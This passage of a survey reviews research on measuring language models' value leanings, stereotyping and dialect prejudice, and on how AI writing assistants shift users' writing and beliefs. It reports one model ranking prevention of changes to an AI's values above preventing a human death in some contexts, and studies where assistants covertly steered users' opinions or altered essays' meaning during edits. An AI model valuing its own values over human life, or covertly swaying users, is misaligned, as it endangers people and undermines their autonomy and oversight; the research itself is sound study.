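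The paper recommends leaving out questions with a ratio above 1, which would typically remove four of the ten for each model. But the excluded questions would differ from model to model, so two dots on the map would no longer be based on the same questions, a problem the paper does not discuss. It would be better to keep every question and draw each model as a region instead of a dot.

### The same choice in a Reddit post and a school essay

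Users vary the task they give a model as well as the format and tone of their questions. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the task matters. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, either with no stated purpose or as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog script. The models reasoned briefly about the task before choosing, and the prompts did not tell them to play a different character.

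In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were largely factual: which is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy. For each model and question, the researchers compared the model's choices between every pair of contexts. The choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons.

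They then repeated the test on one model, Llama 3.3 70B, paraphrasing the question or changing the temperature instead of the context. Context had made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons for this model, while paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30 and temperature in 8 of 150. The temperature result is about 5%, roughly what chance alone would produce with a significance threshold of 0.05. Paraphrasing may not have had much real effect either, since chance would give one or two significant results in 30.

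These percentages measure how often a difference was detectable, which depends on the number of trials as well as the size of the effect. Ranks give a better idea of the effect's size. On matters of taste, the gap in average rank between richer "Global North" countries and "Global South" countries varied by 1.9 places across contexts (the largest possible gap is 7.5 places in either direction). On the factual questions, it varied by 0.4 places. All five models moved towards the Global South when writing a video script, and towards the Global North when the prompt gave no purpose. An audit that uses only questions with no stated purpose, as most do, therefore finds more favouritism towards rich countries than it would in most other settings.

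The second experiment used 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in different regions, sums of money, the survival of animals, and events affecting the AI itself. Some pairs were ones that every model will rank the same way, such as curing Alzheimer's disease above owing a dollar. The overall order was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

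Exchange rates changed more. Mazeika and colleagues had estimated how much of one outcome a model would trade for another, such as how many lives in one country it treats as equal to one life elsewhere. For the median pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues found that the highest rate in any of the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Noise alone would push this ratio above 1, because it compares the two extremes. Between two contexts, the rates typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Some pairs shifted by a factor of 20 or more, but these shifts are suspect because an exchange rate is a ratio, which becomes very large when the outcome in the denominator has a value near zero.

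The task changed how Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked outcomes that matter for safety. When it was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts. Depending on the task, a newspaper could accurately report either that the model puts its own values above human life or that it does not.

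Changing answers with the context is not always a fault. A model that writes a convincing Reddit post has learned how people write on Reddit, including the views they express. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wanted. The context also includes the user's politics. Brazilian researchers found that all 21 models they tested shifted their language towards the user's leaning, according to La Banca's *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (2026).

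### Noise, context and leaning

A model can give different answers to an identical prompt, and asking it more times reduces the effect of this noise on the estimate. If a model supports a policy in 70% of its answers, an estimate of that rate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points with ten answers and about 1.4 with a thousand.

Asking the model more times makes each estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove the differences between contexts. Suppose the model supports the policy in 80% of news articles, 70% of school essays and 30% of Reddit posts. The simple average is 60%, so the model seems to lean in favour. But if four-fifths of its users want Reddit posts and the rest are split evenly between the other two, it supports the policy only 39% of the time. Anyone who reports a leaning therefore has to say which responses it covers, and preferably weight them by how people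 use the model.

By this standard, the broad claim that models lean towards self-expressive answers is well supported. Most of the models on *The Economist*'s map leaned that way, as did all ten that *Measurement Validity* could place, and friendly or combative prompts strengthened the tendency on average. The individualist advice that Jeripity Venkata found suggests a similar leaning and does not depend on a questionnaire. The evidence for a secular leaning is weaker, because four of the ten models in *Measurement Validity* fell on the traditional side of the map. That study also asked its questions only in English, so its results may not hold in other languages.

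The effect of language is at least as well supported. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu gave four models 260 World Values Survey items in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Answers in the same language resembled each other more than answers from the same model did. Buyl and colleagues found that descriptions of politicians differed by language, and so did Waight and colleagues, who used human raters. Because the three studies used such different methods, a shared flaw is unlikely to explain their results.

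Claims about a particular model's exact position are unreliable. A ten-item survey with one kind of prompt is too imprecise to show that a model has the values of Denmark, or that it is closer to Germany than its rival is. Most estimates of the rate at which a model would trade some lives for others are also too imprecise. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are close together on *The Economist*'s map, but a friendlier prompt could separate them. Two related models at opposite ends of an axis are more likely to be really different.

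Models from different regions describe political figures differently, in ways that fit where the models were made. It is unclear whether these differences reflect the makers' own beliefs, the law, the market or the local web.

### What a sound test would include

A good test would fix its questions and prompts in advance, so that researchers cannot choose the wording that gives the most striking result. It would present the options in different orders, allow the model to be neutral or indifferent, and report refusals separately. It would repeat each question at the settings users get, in several languages and in the contexts where people use the model. Its margins of error would account for the choice of questions and prompts as well as random variation in the model's answers, because repeating one question many times provides evidence only about that question.

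When researchers compare a model with people, they should show both the same wording and options, and compare the spread of answers as well as the average. If another language model labels the responses, people need to check its labels in every language.

Even a perfectly repeatable test might not predict how a model behaves elsewhere, a problem that tests of stereotyping share. Researchers therefore also need to check the test's predictions. For example, they could ask twenty models whether adult children have a duty to take in their ageing parents, then collect the advice each model gives to hundreds of people worried about an ageing mother. If the models that affirm the duty in the survey are no more likely to suggest that the mother move in with her child, the survey is not measuring the value that the models convey to users.

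## Measuring representational harm

A model can also treat people unfairly without taking a side on any political question. Suppose someone asks an assistant for twenty short stories about women in their eighties, and in nineteen of them the woman is frail, confused or dying. The stories give a false picture of old women. This is a representational harm, the harm a system does by how it portrays a social group or by leaving the group out. An allocative harm occurs when a system gives a group less of some good, such as jobs or loans. The same model would do this kind of harm if a charity used it to choose volunteers and it ranked older applicants lower because of their age.

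*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) credits the distinction to work by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues in 2017. Crawford presented it that year in a conference speech, "The Trouble with Bias". According to Gizmodo, she said that "bias" in machine learning usually meant an error in estimation or sampling, and that researchers less often discussed its effects on different groups. Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, add quality-of-service harm, in which a system works worse for some people. These kinds of harm overlap, since a model that associates old age with confusion may also rank older applicants lower.

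### Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure

Researchers commonly divide representational harm into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure, but often define these loosely. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) tried to define them precisely, starting from the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that people do things by speaking. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" is making a request, and if it succeeds, the effect is that someone passes the salt. Similarly, Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as things a system does in producing a sentence, and the harm as the effect. They describe that harm as entrenching a social hierarchy that gives some groups less power or status than others.

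On their account, a stereotyping sentence gives a group a trait that supposedly makes its members alike and different from everyone else, and implies that having the trait marks someone as a true member, as in "Old people can't use smartphones". The trait may be flattering, as when people call Asian Americans a "model minority". A demeaning sentence lowers a group's status by setting it apart, as in "Old people are such babies". An erasing sentence ignores differences that matter, for instance by denying that some people exist, as in "There are no gay pensioners".

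Separating a model's outputs from their effects on people shows which harms a test of outputs could detect. An earlier list of harms by Su Lin Blodgett, a researcher on language technology, included a reduced ability to take part in public debate. Corvi and colleagues point out that this is an effect on people, so researchers can't measure it by reading a model's answers. They would have to follow people's behaviour over time.

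However, their own definition of harm does not clearly separate a system's output from its effects. They hold that a stereotype entrenches a hierarchy as soon as the system produces it, which implies that it does so even if nobody reads it. Because this effect follows automatically from the output, no study could test whether it occurs. But experiments can measure changes in what readers believe or feel.

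Some of the categories also involve political judgements. The list of erasing statements includes claims that a group shouldn't get special treatment. Many people who say this about hiring or university admissions think fairness requires identical treatment. A developer who trained a model to avoid every statement on the list would also give it a political leaning.

### Finding what is missing

Erasure is the hardest of the three to measure because the evidence is what is missing from a model's output. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine papers that define or measure erasure in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* and found that the papers looked for quite different things. One measured how often a model names each country, another how much culture a model includes when it describes places, and another how varied a model's invented people are compared with real people's descriptions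 of themselves.

Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who alleges erasure should specify six things. In their example, police officers shot a man, and a summary of a news article about him says that he "died in an officer-involved shooting".

- The target is what the text may have erased, here the officers' role.
- The object of analysis is the text under examination, the summary.
- The base knowledge is what the text ought to reflect, the original article.
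- The background conditions are the social patterns that it should not repeat, such as a habit in news reports of playing down police violence.
- The alternative is a better text, such as "police officers shot and killed him".
- The de-emphasis is how the actual text falls short of the alternative, in this case through wording that hides who fired.

Measuring representational harm depends mostly on the alternative, meaning what the system should have written instead, and few of the nine papers state one. The alternative is fairly easy to write for a summary or a translation, where the original limits what the text should contain, but harder for an open request. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models passages in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that is scarce in training corpora. All six still assigned a higher probability to a continuation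 in standard English than to one in AAL. When they had to choose between two continuations, most again chose standard English, though Gemma 3 chose AAL 63% of the time.

Whether this is erasure depends on what the models should have done. Continuing a user's AAL story in standard English would change the user's voice, but answering a tax question in imitation AAL might seem to mock the person who asked.

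### Word associations

In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced the oldest of the widely used tests, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It examines word vectors, the lists of numbers that a program learns for words based on the contexts they appear in. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) describes WEAT as an adaptation of the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words. WEAT replaces reaction times with the similarity of vectors.

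The test needs two sets of target words, such as male names *X* and female names *Y*, and two sets of attribute words, such as career words *A* and family words *B*. For each name *w*, it calculates

*s*(*w*) = average similarity of *w* to *A* − average similarity of *w* to *B*

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive *s* means that the name is closer to the career words. The effect size is then

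*d* = (average *s* over *X* − average *s* over *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* over all the names

Suppose two male names have *s* values of 0.05 and 0.03, and two female names have −0.03 and −0.05. The averages differ by 0.08 and the standard deviation of all four values is 0.041, so *d* is about 1.9. To check whether chance could explain the difference, researchers reassign the names to the two groups in every possible way, or in many random ways, and count how often the new difference is at least as large as the original.

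Caliskan and colleagues used word vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. Career words were closer to male names and family words to female names, as *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) recounts. The researchers also compared the vectors with American employment figures and found that the jobs closest to women's names tended to have more women working in them. This was early and influential evidence that a program can pick up social patterns from ordinary text.

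The effect size *d* measures how cleanly the two sets of names separate, not how far apart they are. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so if all four values in the example were a hundred times smaller, *d* would still be 1.9. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a mathematical proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns that a high score may be an artefact of how the vectors are spread out.

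An association in the vectors also doesn't show how a system that uses them will behave. In 2021, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation between WEAT scores and bias in programs that used the vectors. WEAT scores apply even less directly to current language models, which represent the same word differently in different sentences.

### Questions with too little information

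*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, tests answers instead of associations. It contains 58,492 multiple-choice questions generated from 325 handwritten templates. In one example, new members of a book club meet the two organisers, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old. The question is "Who was forgetful?", and the options are the older person, the younger person and a phrase such as "not known". The story gives no information about who was forgetful, so "not known" is correct.

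Each story has a second version that supplies the answer, which shows whether a stereotype can override evidence. In the second version of this story, the 22-year-old can't remember some members' names. Each story also has an opposite question, here "Who was not forgetful?", to detect models that pick the older person whatever the question. An answer follows the stereotype if it names the 78-year-old as forgetful or the 22-year-old as not forgetful.

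For the stories with too little information, the score is

score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers that name someone − 1)

Suppose a model gets 100 such questions and correctly answers "not known" to 80. Of the 20 answers that name someone, 15 follow the stereotype and 5 go against it. The second bracket is 2 × 15/20 − 1, or 0.5. Multiplying this by the error rate of 0.2 gives a score of 0.1. Scores range from −1, if every answer goes against the stereotype, to 1, if every answer follows it.

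The formula simplifies to the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of opposite answers, divided by the number of questions, which here is (15 − 5)/100 = 0.1. But a model that never answered "not known" and followed the stereotype on 55 of 100 questions would also score 0.1. It would be judging people without evidence every time, while the first model does so on one question in five. The score therefore means little without the accuracy, and Parrish and colleagues report both.

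The models originally tested with BBQ are now obsolete. None was right on more than 67.5% of the questions that gave too little information to determine the answer, and up to 77% of the wrong answers followed the stereotype. In one template about two students' rooms, the model UnifiedQA said the overweight student was the sloppy one 80% of the time and never named the other student. When the story gave the answer, models were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate if that answer matched a stereotype. BBQ is still used, for example in *MASCRDM* (2026), a paper on checking models during training.

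### Judging the same message in two dialects

People rarely ask an assistant to choose from three options, so researchers also test open-ended text. They usually change one detail of a request, such as a person's name, and compare the resulting stories or judgements. Changing the dialect is particularly revealing because the prompt need not mention any group.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the matched guise, a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American Language (AAL) and translations of them into standard English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each tweet and each translation into a sentence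 such as "A person who says this tends to be", and compared the probabilities that 12 models gave to adjectives as the next word. Tests with unrelated tweets in each dialect gave similar results.

When the prompt named African Americans, the adjectives GPT-4 associated with them most strongly were all favourable, including "intelligent" and "ambitious". When the prompt contained only text in African American Language (AAL), they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The models also matched AAL speakers with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English. In imaginary trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in AAL and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for AAL and 22.8% for standard English.

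No court decides cases this way, and the trials are better evidence of an association than of what a deployed system would do. Hofmann and colleagues also describe the models' hidden stereotypes as more negative than any recorded in people, but the people and the models did different tasks. In surveys from 1933 to 2012, people chose adjectives for a named group, while the models judged tweets. A fair comparison would ask people to judge the same tweets.

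The study also suggests that training on human feedback hides prejudice without removing it. GPT-3.5, which had such training, gave much more favourable adjectives than GPT-3 when the prompt named the group, but not significantly more favourable ones when the prompt contained only the dialect. The feedback is a plausible cause because raters can easily spot an insult to a named group, but it may not be the only one, since the two models also differed in other ways.

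Newer models show the same pattern. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models from nine organisations early in 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts in both dialects. The table shows how the average share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in AAL:

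| Judgement | Change in percentage points | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Attended university | −6.1 | 14 of 19 |
| Angry | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

The biggest differences are probably not the most serious. A model that calls an AAL text unprofessional may be reflecting a convention, however unjust, that many American employers hold. The models were also far less likely to call the writer of an AAL text an "educated speaker" but only slightly less likely to answer that the writer had been to university, so much of the first gap seems to concern style. No such convention explains why, for 22% of the AAL texts and none of the standard English texts, Llama 4 Maverick answered that the writer had been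 in prison.

Two features of the design may have enlarged the gaps. The AAL texts came from applying nine grammatical rules to standard English, which may produce more dialect features than a real speaker would use. The models were also given both dialects mixed together in batches of ten. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The differences were larger when the models rated the two versions together than when they rated each alone, although other versions of Llama did not show this consistently. Employers who use a model to rank applicants are asking for this kind of comparison, so tests on single texts may understate the bias in those rankings.

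Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt made the ratings of AAL worse, and *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports the same for dialects such as Bavarian. By contrast, Hofmann and colleagues found that naming African Americans made the adjectives more favorable. The difference may arise because developers train models not to insult races but pay less attention to dialects.

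Names had much smaller effects than dialect in Törnberg's tests. Eighteen of the 19 models more often judged people with typically Black names to be aggressive, but by an average of only 1.2 points. The difference was statistically significant in one model. On hiring, the models favoured Arab names over white names by 7.6 points and Black names over white names by 3.1. Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected the bias that auditors most often look for. An audit that tested only how names affect hiring would have missed the 30-point penalty for dialect.

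### Output more skewed than the data

Bias amplification occurs when a model's output is more lopsided than the data it learned from. Decoding settings can cause it, as in the property tax example. If 800 of the 1,000 stories about home carers in a corpus refer to the carer as "she", a model that always picks the most likely word will make every carer a woman.

Training can also amplify imbalances in the data. In 2017 Jieyu Zhao and colleagues studied a program that labelled photographs. Women made up 67% of the people cooking in its training pictures, but the program labelled 84% of the cooks in new pictures as women. When a cook's gender was unclear, the label "woman" was usually more likely to be correct.

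Measuring amplification requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the result. If women make up 84% of home carers in a model's stories, 80% in its training corpus and 88% in the actual workforce, the model exaggerates the imbalance in its corpus by 4 points but understates the imbalance in the workforce by 4. Its share of women is also 34 points above an equal split.

The corpus is the right baseline for finding out what training did. But most developers keep their corpora secret, and it is often unclear which part to count, since job advertisements and novels may describe carers differently. The workforce is a better baseline if readers will take the stories as a guide to who does the job, but using it requires choosing a country and a year. Liu and colleagues raise this problem about a 2023 study of "geographic erasure", which compared each country's share of the world's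 English speakers with how readily models completed "I am from" with that country's name. They ask why a model should match those figures rather than, say, each country's share of its users.

Choosing an ideal baseline requires deciding what the stories are for. An equal split is one ideal, but a children's publisher might want only enough male carers for boys to imagine doing the job. None of these baselines can be used to fault a single story, because the skew appears only across many stories.

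BBQ mostly avoids the problem by asking about individuals. Parrish and colleagues accept that some stereotypes reflect real differences in averages, for instance that older adults have more trouble hearing. But an average doesn't show which of two particular people failed to hear something, so "not known" is the right answer whatever the statistics are. The dialect tests use a baseline of no difference, which is easy to defend for judgments about prison but harder for judgments about professional tone.

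### Whether the tests measure harm

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. The papers often gave vague or inconsistent reasons for their tests and rarely explained who was harmed, or how. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) examined four popular test sets made of pairs of contrasting sentences. Many pairs did not express a recognisable stereotype, or differed in more than the group they mentioned. We can infer little about prejudice from a model's preference between the sentences in such a pair.

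BBQ addresses part of this criticism. Parrish and colleagues linked each template to a published source that documents the stereotype, and kept a question only if at least four of five raters agreed with the intended answer. But most categories have just 25 templates, and they say that a score near zero does not prove that a model is unbiased.

A more basic objection is that all these tests examine output, while the harm happens to people. A stereotype in a story may change nobody's mind, and an assistant that is polite to everyone may still leave some users feeling that it was not made for them. Testing output still makes sense, because developers control it and can check it before release. For slurs and plain insults, the output is probably enough evidence of harm. For subtler portrayals, such as a slight excess of frail old women, nobody can tell how much harm a score represents without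 studying readers.

Tests also reflect the assumptions of the country where they were written. BBQ took most of its categories from American employment law, so it has no questions about caste. Researchers have written versions for other countries, including *BharatBBQ* (2025) for India and *PakBBQ* (2025) for Pakistan. Translation alone would not be enough, because a stereotype that is familiar in the United States may be unknown in Pakistan. Methods are easier to adapt to another country than questions are. For example, the study of German dialects paired sentences in seven regional dialects with standard German, and took its list of traits from research on how Germans regard dialect speakers.

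Refusals can distort measurements of bias. A model that answers "not known" to every BBQ question gets a perfect bias score of zero on the stories with too little information, but it gets every question wrong on the stories that contain the answer. On those, the formula in *MASCRDM* would give it −100 out of 100, the same score as a model that contradicted every stereotype. In Törnberg's dialect test, three Gemini models gave usable answers only 75% to 80% of the time because they refused some of the negative questions, and the analysis left out the missing answers. If the models tended to refuse where they would otherwise have called an AAL speaker toxic or lazy, the true gaps are larger than reported.

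Reporting refusals separately for each group would expose some of this. So would setting tasks where caution doesn't produce a good answer, such as writing a story about an 84-year-old woman who has just moved house.

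## What a model's leanings do to its users

Tests of a model's output can show that it favours one side or portrays a group badly, but not whether this affects anyone. Suppose the worried son uses an AI assistant to write to his sister about their mother. The assistant could change what he writes, what his sister thinks of him, and what he believes about care homes. Each effect needs its own evidence, because he might send a sentence he doesn't believe, or change his mind without accepting any of the assistant's wording.

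### Assistants biased on purpose

The first large experiment on beliefs used autocomplete, which suggests how to continue a text as someone types. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 American adults to write a short reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest received suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-3, which had instructions, hidden from the participants, to argue that social media is good or that it is bad. GPT-3 took the assigned side in 86% of the full sentences it suggested.

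Another 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence. Participants with a biased assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as those who wrote alone. The effect was largest among people who finished in less than 160 seconds, but it was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes, so haste explains only part of it.

Participants' beliefs changed less than their writing did. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect size, *d*, was 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. A *d* of 0.2 would mean that the average user's opinion was further in the assistant's direction than the opinions of about 58% of people who wrote alone.

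Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the writing task, and they surveyed participants minutes after it. A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), did ask for opinions beforehand. Its two experiments involved 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education, some of them with a GPT-3.5 assistant that favoured the tests. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that the assistant's users ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone.

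A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less, so new information cannot be the whole explanation. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggestions. These users are not a random sample, but in the 2023 experiment people accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant. If the same was true here, this group included a larger share of opponents of testing than the other users did, which would tend to hide a shift towards the assistant's view.

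In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who used a biased GPT-4 assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its position, while people who wrote alone did not.

### Why warnings did not help

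Few users noticed the bias. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. About three-quarters of users in the 2026 experiments found the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected people to resist the AI's bias once they knew about it, so in the second experiment they warned some participants before the task and told others immediately afterwards. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, explains in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that they told people the AI would be, or had been, biased. Neither group's views shifted any less than those of people who were told nothing.

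The experiments were not designed to find the mechanism, but Williams-Ceci described three possibilities to Dolan. People may adjust their views to match what they have written, infer their views from it, or find that one side's arguments now come to mind more easily. Any of these would help explain why the warnings failed. A warning gives people a reason to distrust the assistant, but by then the influence would come from their own essay or memory, which they have no reason to distrust.

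Warnings may work better when the persuasion is open. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning on people who then talked with a model that was trying to change their minds, and reports that the warning offered some protection. Users can treat a model's argument in a chat as an opponent's case because it appears as the other party's message, whereas an autocomplete suggestion appears in the middle of their own sentence.

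All these assistants kept to one side much more consistently than ordinary ones do. Jakesch and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side, so they had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Without it, the assistant would have produced text that agreed with many of the people it was supposed to influence. An ordinary assistant's leaning probably matters most at the start of a text, before the user has taken a position.

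### What ordinary assistants change in a text

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues studied models that had not been told to take sides. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 27 had the model write a large part of the essay. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people who wrote alone.

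This comparison is weaker than it looks because the heavy users chose to be heavy users. Someone with no strong opinion about money might be more likely to rely heavily on the model and also more likely to submit a neutral essay. Only a comparison of all 55 with the other 45 would preserve the random assignment. The heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were as satisfied with the result as people who wrote alone.

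A second test by the same researchers avoids the problem of self-selection. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay after receiving an expert's comments. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original drafts and the comments to three models to compare each model's revision with the student's own.

The students' revisions changed the meaning of their essays slightly and in various directions. The models' revisions changed it more, mostly towards support for self-driving cars, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the advantages of the cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", and Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. When told to make minimal edits, the models still removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns,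 and with them much of the first-person writing. The measure of meaning reflects changes in style as well as argument, so it cannot show how often a model altered a student's conclusion.

People might check the text more carefully when their reputation depends on it. To test this, the researchers examined reviews for a 2026 machine-learning conference that bans AI-generated reviews. They selected about 9,000 papers that each had one human-written review and one that a detection program classed as AI-generated. The reviews classed as AI-generated gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones (the paper's abstract puts the gap at a full point, which does not match these figures). They also dealt less with whether a paper was clear and more with whether others could reproduce its results. Reviewers who break the rule may be less careful in other ways, so the models may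 not account for the whole difference.

### How readers see the writer

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, measured the effect on readers. They asked 1,501 British adults to consider three political proposals each, such as compulsory vaccination against COVID-19. For each proposal, participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph. Asked to edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, participants changed it only 23% of the time, and usually only slightly. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and about half of the time one reason they gave was that it expressed their opinion better.

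About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. The table shows how the average rating changed, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the same person's opinion came in an AI paragraph:

| Readers' impression | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Informative text | +23.4 |
| Optimistic writer | +9.6 |
| Clear text | +9.5 |
| Confident writer | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme writer | +4.5 |
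| Angry writer | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the writers were richer and better educated, and were more likely to assume that English was their first language. The changes were smaller, but still present, when the model only improved or rewrote a finished paragraph. All three models changed readers' impressions in much the same way.

The writers welcomed some of these changes, such as seeming clearer, but most did not want to seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, those who saw a notice that AI tends to make political opinions look more extreme edited the text no more often than the others. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not help either. The researchers then had the model write several versions and used reward models to pick the one closest to the writer's position. This removed about 55% of the exaggeration, but writers preferred the AI version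 in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. Readers tend to see confident, clear writers as more extreme, so making the writers seem less extreme also made them seem less confident and clear.

Differences in the tasks may explain why AI made essays more neutral in one study and writers more extreme in the other. Abdulhai and colleagues' heavy users could ask the model to answer an open question, while Röttger and colleagues gave the model a person's position to express. A model that avoids taking sides when it is not told which side to take, but argues fluently for any position it is given, would produce both results.

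AI paragraphs also influenced readers more than human ones did. In a game with real money, 802 readers could entrust up to 20p to a paragraph's author, and they gave 1.6p more on average when the paragraph was an AI one. Among nearly 8,000 other readers, AI paragraphs shifted opinions by 1.4 points more on a 100-point scale, so an assistant can affect the opinions of people who have never used it. The advantage in persuasion came from paragraphs in which AI had greatly changed how the writer came across. The person's own paragraph may simply have been weak in those cases, since AI changed readers' impressions most when the original was poor.

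### How writers come to write alike

When many people use the same model, their writing can become more similar, an effect known as homogenisation. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe it with a simple formula. If writers repeatedly adjust towards the same model, each one's style eventually settles at

final style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style

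where λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the writer conforms. Suppose one writer prefers to use "I" in 60% of sentences and another in 20%, while the model uses it in 30%. If λ is 0.5, they end up at 45% and 25%, and the gap between them falls from 40 points to 20. If λ is 0.9, they end up at 33% and 29%.

In this theory, retraining the model on the users' own writing would not restore the lost variety. The shared style would move to 40%, the average of the two writers' preferences, and with λ at 0.5 the writers would settle at 50% and 30%, still 20 points apart. A separate model for each writer, updated mainly from that person's text, could preserve more of the difference. The formula describes only style, and its results depend on how much people actually conform.

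Writers may have good reasons to conform. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model improved people's stories but made the stories more alike. Only someone who read many of the stories would have noticed the loss of variety.

Writers may also converge on a style that suits some of them better than others. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans completed four short writing tasks in English. The tasks were to write about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email the boss asking for two weeks' leave. About half received short suggestions from GPT-4o, which had no instruction to favour any culture. Its first suggestion to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for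 the festival, though it adapted once they supplied some Indian context.

The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, where 1 is the maximum. A program that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails, which mention no national dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, so the suggestions changed style as well as subject matter. Indians moved towards the Americans' natural style more than the reverse, but both effects were small (*d* of 0.22 and 0.12).

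The essays about Diwali show how cultural detail can disappear when people use the suggestions. One Indian who wrote without the suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, while one who used them wrote of family gatherings, joy and warmth, which would fit almost any festival. There is much less evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Without them, 13 of 24 Indians chose an Indian public figure, and with them 16 of 36 did, a difference that chance could easily produce. The rise in similarity is also less certain than the study reports, because its test treats 6,960 pairs of texts from 118 people as if they were independent.

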